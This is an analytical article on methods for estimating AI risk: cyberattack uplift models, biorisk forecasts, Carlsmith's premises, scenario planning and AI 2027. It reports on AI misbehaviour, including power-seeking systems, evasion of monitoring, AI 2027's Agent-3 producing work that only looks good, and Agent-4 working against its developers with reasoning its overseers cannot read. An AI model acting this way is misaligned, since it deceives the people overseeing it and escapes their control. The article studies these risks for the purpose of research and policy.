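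Benchmarks are a poor fit for ransom negotiations, as they are for phishing. Murray and colleagues tied ransom negotiations to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files.

Finally, SaferAI combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round keeps a pessimist's high figures together instead of mixing them with other experts' lower ones. The results give the average total and how often the total exceeds any given amount.

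The ranges matter as much as the best guesses. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is:

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If an expert's best guess is 60 gangs and the limits of the distribution are 40 and 200, the average is (40 + 4 × 60 + 200) / 6 = 80. The model uses this average, which is a third higher than the best guess because the distribution extends further above 60 than below it.

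### What the cyber study found

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for one of the nine threat models, ransomware against small companies. That model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each person, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight, the team prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and had one human specialist look for implausible answers.

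The human experts' reasons are perhaps more informative than their numbers. Several doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware gangs, because the main obstacle is reputation rather than technical skill. A criminal needs a reputation to work with an established gang, and LockBit, one of the best known, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without a partner by using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about whether existing gangs would want to attack more often, since each attack might draw police attention.

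Some of the estimates look doubtful. One expert put a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate whatever the AI system could do. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. Some did, but others were nearly as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it.

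The team could compare human and machine estimates only on the ransomware model. The probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the language model's figures for quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the machine's. If the humans are right, the results for the other eight models are probably too low, but nobody knows whether they are, because no record exists of what AI has added to ransomware losses.

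Murray and colleagues list the machine estimates for each factor in this scenario. The middle column below is for AI systems of late 2025, and the last is for a system that can reliably do even the hardest of the tasks used from both benchmarks.

| Most likely value | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
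| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Most of the changes are modest. Multiplying the most likely values of all the factors, including those not in the table, gives a total about 2.5 times the baseline for the AI of late 2025 and five to six times for the stronger system. This calculation is crude, and Murray and colleagues warn against it because it ignores the ranges.

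The simulation keeps the ranges, which are wide. With the AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated totals fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a roughly two-hundredfold spread. The most likely total, $103 million, is close to the $102 million baseline, but that doesn't show that AI had no effect. The two figures aren't comparable, because the most likely total is the peak of a lopsided distribution, far below its average, and the baseline is a product of best guesses.

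Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was for amateurs who use phishing emails to commit invoice fraud. The estimates fell in the other two, which cover espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That may be true, but part of the fall comes from the language model's ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline best guess for some factor is 20, in a range from 10 to 200, and the best guess with AI is 25, in a range from 15 to 40. The best guess rises by a quarter, but the average under SaferAI's formula falls from 48 to 26.

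No single factor drove the increases in every scenario. Depending on the scenario, attackers gained from more attempts, better attempts, more accomplices or richer victims. Amateurs didn't consistently gain more than experts, which is evidence against the assumption that AI mainly helps the unskilled, though this result depends on the machine estimates.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help people compare risks and see whether those risks are rising or falling. The direction seems fairly reliable, at least for the stronger systems. The comparison between scenarios is less reliable, because an artefact of the machine estimates can turn an increase into a decrease.

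Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every Cybench task it was given when allowed repeated attempts, so on that benchmark a real model matched the study's hypothetical future system within a few months. Progress on BountyBench is less clear. The study used a score of 12.5%, from an OpenAI system built on o3. The public leaderboard had no results for newer systems, so the team thought it had probably underestimated current uplift. Half of the ten factors in the ransomware model depend on BountyBench, including the number of gangs and how often they attack.

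Researchers could also measure uplift directly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at RAND did this with a trial of people working with and without AI. Such trials are expensive and can't measure uplift from AI systems that don't exist yet, and researchers can't recruit a leading state's spies to take part.

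### Adding up the steps or asking for the total

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the work, questioned whether the steps were worth estimating. The commenter thought cybersecurity experts would do better by studying a new AI system and directly estimating the damage it would do in a year, because they could allow for things the formula leaves out. For example, many more criminals will attempt attacks if they become very profitable, and if losses become painful, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in.

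SaferAI's researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single broad question would leave each expert picturing a different situation. They also cited studies in which estimates built up from parts were better than direct ones, but conceded that the studies were old and might not apply. The commenter wasn't persuaded by agreement on the individual steps, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree with the model that combines the steps, and the model then hides their uncertainty.

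SaferAI asks for the probability of each step on the assumption that the previous one worked, so the steps are linked. But its model treats the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage as independent, as its researchers acknowledge. Suppose gangs make either four or eight attempts a year and succeed either 10% or 30% of the time, with each value equally likely. If the two are unrelated, the average is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 successes per gang a year. If success encourages gangs to attack more often, the average is (4 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.3) / 2 = 1.4, and the worst combination occurs half the time instead of a quarter.

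SaferAI's researchers know of ways to include such links but worry that experts would estimate them badly. They would like to check the detailed estimate against a direct one, but have so far lacked the time and money. Until someone compares both estimates with real losses, the choice between them depends mostly on their purpose. A direct estimate may well be more accurate, but a hospital can't use it to decide between better backups and better email filters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, also argues for using numbers, because a model with explicit steps lets people find the main sources of their disagreement.

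SaferAI's researchers also appeal to the history of nuclear power. The official American reactor study of 1975 drew fierce criticism, and the regulator withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor events contributed more to the danger than the spectacular failures regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with minor events. The precedent supports trying to put numbers on AI risks, though reactor engineers had blueprints and didn't have to consider that the machine might try to outwit them.

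Rare disasters are hard to estimate with either method. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $900 million, the average is about $10 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, focuses on one such extreme, in which AI helps attackers develop self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya. GovAI notes that few published risk models explain how an AI system's hacking skills would lead to harm.

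### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

Biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that never happened, without the decades of breach reports that cybersecurity experts can consult. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that expert judgement would have to supply the critical estimates of uplift if SaferAI's method were applied to biological attacks. The paper therefore recommends training these experts in estimation and recruiting people who know biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who can interpret a benchmark.

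The largest exercise of this kind is a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Its panel had 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems.

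The experts' median estimate fell to 0.4% when they assumed that companies making synthetic DNA had to screen their orders and that AI developers kept their models proprietary and protected them against misuse. These safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI had added. On these figures, the danger is serious but mostly avoidable, and much of the remedy would have to come from outside the AI industry.

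Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested existing systems, they found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached that level by April 2025, so the experts' estimate of a future danger already applied to the present.

The yearly risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5%. People who imagine AI passing such a test after 2030 may also imagine cheaper DNA synthesis and better laboratory robots, which could account for some of the extra risk in their answers. Experts whose forecasts of AI's abilities were off by more than five years may also have overestimated or underestimated the harm. We won't soon learn the true risk from experience, because fifty years without such an epidemic would be 86% likely if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and still 47% likely if it were 1.5%.

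Many steps also separate a test score from an epidemic. Righetti and Halstead's 2025 estimates, as described by Murray and colleagues, start from a measure closer to the harm. They estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would be if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. A trial using harmless substitutes could in principle show whether AI has that effect, which would leave experts with one less step to guess.

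### Carlsmith's six premises

For loss of control, there are no past attacks and no baseline without AI. The best-known attempt to put numbers on it is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. He gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

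| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
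| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in 2022 raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising the two 40% figures to 57% is enough to double the product, and few people could estimate precisely enough to defend one of those numbers over the other.

The reviewers who assigned probabilities to the same premises reached estimates much further apart than that. David Thorstad, a philosopher, arrived at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at more than 77%. Even so, the shared premises let readers see which steps each reviewer doubted.

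### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one surprise doesn't prove that a 2% estimate was wrong. Yudkowsky objects to the method because a candidate who has already cleared three hurdles is evidently stronger than expected, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%.

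People also hesitate to give very high probabilities. An estimator who never goes above 80% can't get more than about 26% when multiplying the probabilities of six premises, even if all six are nearly certain. At 95% each, the result would be 74%.

Dependence between the steps can matter just as much. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of three premises has a 70% chance of being true if they are hard to control and a 10% chance if they are easy to control. Each premise is then 40% likely overall, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 6.4%. The correct probability that all three are true is the average of 0.7³ and 0.1³, which is 17.2%. Someone who reasons step by step reaches this answer only by raising the second probability to about 63% and the third to about 69%, because each premise that holds is evidence that control is hard.

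Carlsmith's argument is less exposed to this than Silver's forecast. He states the probabilities conditionally, and one of them is 95%. His fifth figure drops back to 40%, but permanent disempowerment is a far more extreme event than $1 trillion of damage, so the drop isn't necessarily a mistake. It is harder to judge whether he fully imagined a world where the first four premises had come true, and he may not have been able to tell either.

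The premises also describe only one route to catastrophe. AI might cause one by helping people build weapons, through systems that don't plan in the way Carlsmith describes, or after 2070. If those routes together had an independent 3% chance, the total would be about 8%, not 5%. Carlsmith's figure is therefore best read as an estimate for his own scenario, not for the total risk from AI. A funder who compared it with an estimate covering every kind of biological attack would be leaving out the other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

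Defenders of step-by-step estimates can point out that the same method produces a high risk when the steps are the ones needed for survival. In his 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive and that failure at any of them could be enough for disaster. Someone who divides survival into six stages and gives each an 80% chance of success will get a 74% chance of disaster. Estimating the risk both ways is an easy test. Someone who gets 5% from one list and 74% from the other knows that at least one of them is wrong, and can look for the step responsible.

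### Loss-of-control models in 2026

Later researchers have mostly avoided giving a single probability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) sets out a score for individual AI systems, based on tests of misaligned motives (M), capabilities that could enable harm (C), and the ability to evade monitoring (E).

LoC = M × C × E

Multiplying the factors reflects the view that all three must be present. A capable system with bad motives remains controllable if it can't avoid being watched. A score of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% chance of losing control, since nobody has established how often systems with that score escape their operators. Averaging within each factor can also hide a danger. A system that excels at one way of evading monitors and fails at nine others would score 0.1 for evasion, although one way may be all it needs. The framework lets assessors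 limit the tests to those relevant to a particular scenario, which helps if they have thought of the right scenario.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses two methods instead of step-by-step probabilities. STPA is an analysis of controllers and feedback, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method is used to find dangers that build up through ordinary variations in how people work. For example, a team might start by checking every action an AI agent proposes, then check fewer as the agent proves reliable and deadlines tighten, without anyone breaking a rule. An analyst can recommend a minimum level of checking without knowing the probability of disaster, but can't say how much risk that minimum removes.

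SaferAI's researchers are also taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control than they took to cyberattacks.

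## Planning with several possible futures

Planners who distrust the probabilities in a risk model can instead test their plans against a set of scenarios. To build the set, they start with the uncertainties that would change their decision.

Suppose a foundation wants to reduce the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Its staff pick three uncertainties: whether AI progress is fast or slow, whether alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) is easy or hard, and whether one developer leads or several do. These give eight combinations. The staff drop the two with slow progress and a single leader, because rivals would have time to catch up. They merge the two with fast progress and easy alignment, because the number of developers would hardly affect their plans in either case. They write a short story for each of the five remaining futures and test two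 proposals against them.

| Future | Ten-year alignment research programme | Agreement among developers to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, easy | Too late, and little needed | Little needed |
| Fast, hard, one leader | Too late | Nobody to agree with |
| Fast, hard, several leaders | Too late on its own | Useful |
| Slow, easy, several leaders | Little needed | Little needed |
| Slow, hard, several leaders | Useful | Useful |

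Neither proposal helps if progress is fast, alignment is hard and one developer leads, so the foundation might fund something else for that case, such as outside inspectors at the leading company. The agreement could also make the research programme useful by slowing progress that would otherwise be fast. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to change a feature of the world that another has to accept. For example, governments and developers can perhaps set the pace of AI progress, though the foundation can't.

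### Cutting millions of combinations

Three yes-or-no uncertainties are manageable, but planners usually have more. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of ten uncertainties with five possible values each, which make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each combination would need about 800 working years.

The simplest way to avoid analyzing every combination of uncertainties is to consider each one separately. Hua and Belfield did this in a study of European competition law that Convergence Analysis describes, because their uncertainties produced 486 combinations. But this misses how uncertainties interact. For example, most people concerned about safety would rather have twenty years than five to prepare for very powerful AI, but they might prefer to have the benefits sooner if alignment turns out to be easy.

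Planners can also discard combinations that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this for a set of scenarios it built between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 uncertainties that could change major decisions, then kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they would largely follow from how autonomous AI systems become. The team turned each remaining uncertainty into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

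The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were implausible together. One rule removed every future in which the American and Chinese governments race for AI supremacy but AI can't automate AI research, because the team assumed that neither government would treat AI as such an urgent matter of national security without that capability. Excluding one pair of answers removes a quarter of all the combinations, in this case 128.

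Such rules can exclude more futures than their makers intend. Unless a future includes an international agreement, CFG excludes it if one developer is at least a year ahead of all its rivals while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both would arguably be true if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, so the rule also excludes a future that Western governments would badly want to prepare for.

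CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these futures unlikely. A minister who used the scenarios to decide whether to restrict such models would therefore see mostly cases in which open access leads to harm.

Planners can use a survey for part of the selection. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 uncertainties, ten with three possible values each and four with four, giving 15,116,544 combinations. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and people from AI safety forums to score each value for likelihood and impact. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge.

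The researchers then paired the values and averaged their scores. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, scored 0.51 for likelihood. A competitive, moderately fast transition to advanced AI scored 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. After the researchers removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, 1,120 remained. A clustering program sorted these into four groups of pairs with similar scores, and each group became the basis of a scenario.

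The method therefore never evaluates any of the 15 million complete combinations. The average score for a pair also isn't the chance that both things happen, which would be 28% here if the scores were probabilities and the two were independent. The scores don't behave like probabilities, because respondents rated each value separately. They gave 42% to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 66% to its arriving in 20 to 40 years and 43% to a later date, which adds up to 151%. The user of the program decides how many groups it makes, so the number of scenarios isn't a finding.

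Convergence Analysis notes that the four scenarios are only as predictive as the experts behind them, which is a problem for a method that people adopt because they think experts forecast AI badly. The survey is better evidence of which futures informed people took seriously in 2022 than of what will happen.

Convergence Analysis also describes work by Clarke and colleagues, who keep the connections between uncertainties and draw them in a diagram. The diagram has 26 main factors that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, directly or through each other. A planner can represent a policy as a change to one factor and trace its effects through the diagram. This avoids the need to write separate scenarios, but the planner has to get the connections right at the start, even though the events involved have never happened.

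### Three sets and their uses

CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and remains useful but narrow. In Big AI, a few companies control capable AI agents. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows development, but progress is much faster in Arms Race and Takeoff. CFG assigned no likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to consider the decisions that could lead to each future. While CFG was working on its scenarios, the British Government Office for Science published its own set for AI in 2030. Both groups used morphological analysis, which CFG took as support for its choice of technique.

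For the scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND (2025) avoided a long list of combinations by starting with two axes. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, then asked whether one actor or several would develop it and who would gain power as a result. They revised the scenarios after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios for their impact and say that some may be unlikely.

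| Set | Axes | Scenarios | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 uncertainties about technology, rivalry and control | Balancing Act; Accelerating Change; Shadow Intelligent Networks; Emergence | Exploring risks to international security |
| CFG | Fast or gradual progress; one dominant developer or many | Plateau; Big AI; Diplomacy; Arms Race; Takeoff | Testing policies, especially European ones |
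| Pavel and colleagues, several developers | The United States gains; its adversaries gain; both lose; development halts | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; Cold War 2; The Wild Frontier; The Corked Bottle | Preparing American policymakers for extreme outcomes |
| Pavel and colleagues, one leading developer | The same four outcomes | The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage; The AGI Coup; Mushroom Cloud Computing | The same |

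RAND's second axis is an odd choice for testing plans because it fixes the outcome, which a plan is supposed to change. A government can't learn whether export controls work by trying them in a future already defined as an American success. Pavel and colleagues partly make up for this by listing each scenario's assumptions. The coalition of democracies, for example, succeeds only if the United States keeps its lead in research and talent, its allies cooperate on restricting chips, and developers can make AGI reliable. Officials can watch for signs that any of these assumptions is failing. The RAND team also questions the assumption about the US lead, since a country close behind the leader might get most of the benefits.

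The axis also determines which dangers are easy to see. A future in which AI helps someone cause an epidemic but the balance between the great powers hardly changes has no obvious place among the eight. Someone comparing biological risks with the risk of war would need a different set of futures.

### Which futures look less plausible in late 2026

Events have contradicted Plateau more than the other scenarios. In its main storyline, AI companies run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. But AI systems kept improving, as Claude Opus 4.6's Cybench result showed, and the largest technology companies have kept increasing their spending on data centres. In August, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, described AI progress as continuing "at a steady pace". In Plateau, talk of an AI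 arms race has also largely faded by now, but the CNAS report is entirely about how AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

The storyline got some things right, such as coding agents becoming routine in software teams by the middle of the year. One of its two endings, A Bright Winter, depends on the slowdown lasting. In the other, Decentralised Mayhem, there is a breakthrough in 2027 and hackers then exploit a powerful model that anyone can download, which could still happen without a slowdown first.

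Balancing Act, the mildest of Kilian and colleagues' scenarios, looks weaker too. In it, the big technology companies lose their dominance in AI, and advanced AI arrives only after about 2062. In Emergence, very capable AI arrives before 2042, which looks more reasonable than it did in 2022, but the breakthrough happens outside the West, while in reality American companies still lead.

The RAND futures are harder to judge because they have no dates and begin once AGI is close or has arrived. The New '90s, in which foreign developers are more than a year behind the Americans, is perhaps a little less plausible. CFG took the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead may narrow, and added an ending to Takeoff with developers in more countries. No treaty or war has halted AGI development, but The Corked Bottle and Mushroom Cloud Computing give no date for such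 a halt.

A planner who now pays less attention to Plateau has given it a lower probability, even without writing down a number.

### Choosing a plan without probabilities

The main reason to use several scenarios is that AI forecasts have a poor record. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey in which experts disagreed widely and gave different answers when a question was reworded, and a 2019 tournament in which forecasters narrowly beat chance. If nobody knows which future is coming, it makes sense to choose a plan that works in several, as the hospital's offline backups do. Pavel and colleagues add that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it.

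Most plans do well in some futures and badly in others. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects and measures their value in a common unit of harm prevented.

| Project | Fast future | Slow future |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 6 |

If *p* is the probability of the fast future, the expected values are:

X: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

Y: 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 2*p*

X is better if 2 + 8*p* is greater than 6 − 2*p*, which means *p* is above 40%.

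A funder who refuses to estimate *p* needs another rule. One is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the gap between what a project achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same future. The largest regret is 4 for X, if the future is slow, and 6 for Y, if it is fast, so a funder using this rule chooses X. Another common rule is to choose the project with the better worst case. That is Y, which achieves at least 4, while X may achieve only 2. Two funders who consider the same scenarios and refuse to use probabilities can therefore still choose different projects.

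A funder using the regret rule would still pick X with excellent evidence that the future will be slow. At a 10% chance of a fast future, X is worth 2.8 on average and Y 5.8. Adding a project that nobody chooses can also change the funder's choice. If project Z is added, worth 1 in the fast future and 12 in the slow one, the largest regrets become 10 for X, 6 for Y and 9 for Z, so the funder picks Y instead.

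If results are proportional to funding, a funder can reduce the worst-case regret by splitting the money. Putting 60% into X and 40% into Y leaves a regret of 2.4 in either future, which is less than the worst-case regret from funding either project alone. But many projects don't work at a fraction of their size, and a funder who is confident about *p* would still get more on average by backing a single project.

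Convergence Analysis accepts that planners will often have to decide which futures are more likely, and recommends scenarios partly as a way to find the right questions to forecast. In the example, the funder only needs to forecast whether *p* is above 40%. Two experts who put it at 50% and 90% disagree a great deal about AI but should both choose X. If they say 25% and 60%, their disagreement affects the choice, and it may be worth paying for better evidence. The values in the table also need checking, since the threshold would fall to 25% if X were worth 4 in the slow future.

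This seems a better use of scenario sets than treating them as a substitute for probability. Planners can't avoid probability entirely, because they judge likelihood when they throw out implausible combinations.

### Theories of victory

Testing plans also requires some idea of success. With a threat model, planners can ask whether a policy blocks the route to harm. A theory of victory describes a way humanity could avoid an existential catastrophe, and planners can ask whether a policy helps bring it about. Convergence Analysis suggests that theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy to achieve one outcome than to avoid many. Researchers have published far fewer theories of victory than threat models.

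Suppose the theory is that governments agree to limit the most powerful AI systems until researchers know how to make them safe. This only works if the United States and China sign, inspectors can find hidden data centres, and researchers use the extra time well. A funder can ask which of these conditions is getting the least help. RAND's Corked Bottle is a useful test of the theory because in it both countries sign a treaty after an AI accident and then evade it, and the inspections are too patchy to reassure either side. A funder who had planned to spend everything on getting the treaty signed might move some of the money to inspection methods.

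Some theories work only in certain futures. Better training techniques, for example, may be enough if alignment is easy. Anthropic's published strategy, as Convergence Analysis describes it, covers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. In the pessimistic case those techniques fail, and the company would use its methods for measuring safety to convince others that the problem can't be solved. Developing these methods is therefore worthwhile in all three cases, although their purpose differs in each.

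Convergence Analysis wants a theory of victory to be plausible, to guide action, and to keep reducing the risk over time. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a twentieth every year, the total never exceeds about 18%. A treaty that only holds the risk steady would fail the third requirement, but it might be much easier to achieve than a permanent solution. Convergence Analysis thinks such a treaty may still be worth pursuing, to allow more time to find a permanent solution.

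## Detailed forecasts of a single future

Some forecasters write one future at length, with dates, to show in more detail than a short scenario can how one event might cause the next. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as its AI systems go from being unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to outperforming people at everything by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

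The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. He wrote the story with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging.

Kokotajlo had published an earlier forecast of AI up to 2026, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that AI systems would reason step by step in text, developers would spend more computing power on each answer, governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs would cost $100 million. He also got many things wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the years since.

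Kokotajlo says he relied almost entirely on intuition for the 2021 post, so its success is a moderate reason to take his intuition seriously. It isn't a stronger reason because Alexander helped with the sequel, so he isn't a neutral judge of the post, and because few people would have heard of the post if it had failed.

### How the team wrote it

The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and asking what would follow from each. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and they arrived at the disaster, in which OpenBrain keeps racing against China. They then wrote a second branch from roughly the same starting point, in which the company slows down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Since they set out to make the second ending hopeful, readers shouldn't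 treat the two as equally likely.

They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, with separate estimates of when AI would automate coding, how quickly AI would improve after that, and how much money it would earn.

### From automated coding to a takeover

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its system Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster, so it learns in a week what would have taken a week and a half without AI. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), and the race becomes tighter.

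In March, Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder". OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments take computing power and someone must choose which ones to run. OpenBrain then trains its systems to choose experiments as well, and Agent-4 becomes better at AI research than any person.

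Agent-3 has learned to produce work that looks good to the company but isn't always good. Agent-4 has its own goals and works against its developers. When the developers find evidence of this, they can either stop using their best system, and perhaps lose their lead over China, or keep using it. In the hopeful ending, they shut Agent-4 down.

The parts of this chain have very different kinds of support.

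| Link in the story | Main support |
|---|---|
| AI gets much better at coding through 2026 | Trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores |
| A superhuman coder arrives in early 2027 | A mathematical model, with several inputs that the forecasters guessed |
| Superhuman coders lead to superintelligence within a year | A second model of a process nobody has observed |
| AI systems develop goals that nobody intended | Theory, some experiments on existing systems, and judgement |
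| China steals a leading system and the race intensifies | Judgement about spies, security and governments |
| OpenBrain races on or slows down | Judgement, helped by the tabletop exercises |

The team considers the forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thinks the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. They regard April 2027 as the last point in the story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. The danger starts later, when Agent-4 appears, so their best evidence doesn't cover it.

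Whether researchers can read the AI systems' reasoning has a large effect on the outcome of *AI 2027*. In March 2027, OpenBrain lets its systems reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, because such a list can hold more than a thousand times as much information as a word. Researchers can then no longer read what a system is thinking. As far as the team knew at the time of writing, no leading company had put this method into its best models. The team adds that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. A funder who doubts every date in *AI 2027* could still conclude that research on keeping AI reasoning readable may be worth supporting.

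### The conjunction problem

If a story has ten details, each 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all ten come true is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

*AI 2027* has hundreds of details, so the chance that it comes true as written is practically zero. The same is true of any equally detailed story, including one in which AI progress stalls.

The details aren't independent, though, because many of them depend on whether AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, and that each of the ten details is 95% likely if it does and 65% likely if it doesn't. Each detail is still 80% likely overall, but the chance of all ten is now the average of 0.95¹⁰ and 0.65¹⁰, which is about 31%. The main uncertainty is then about the speed-up, so a reader deciding whether to believe the story should spend most of their time on that.

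Most of the details also don't matter much. OpenBrain could still lose control of Agent-4 if the weights were stolen in June instead of February, or never stolen at all. When Kokotajlo announced the story, he said he hoped it would "rhyme with reality". That is a reasonable standard for a story, but it is loose enough that a great many futures could be said to meet it. It would help to state in advance which outcomes would show that the story had failed. I would not count a wrong stock market forecast, but I would probably count an AI system that researchers can read and easily correct.

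### The most likely year and the median

The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for transformative AI to arrive (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Many readers took the title as a prediction that it would arrive in 2027, so in November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining the difference.

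These invented probabilities show how the two can differ:

| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 47% |
| Running total | 5% | 20% | 32% | 41% | 48% | 53% | 100% |

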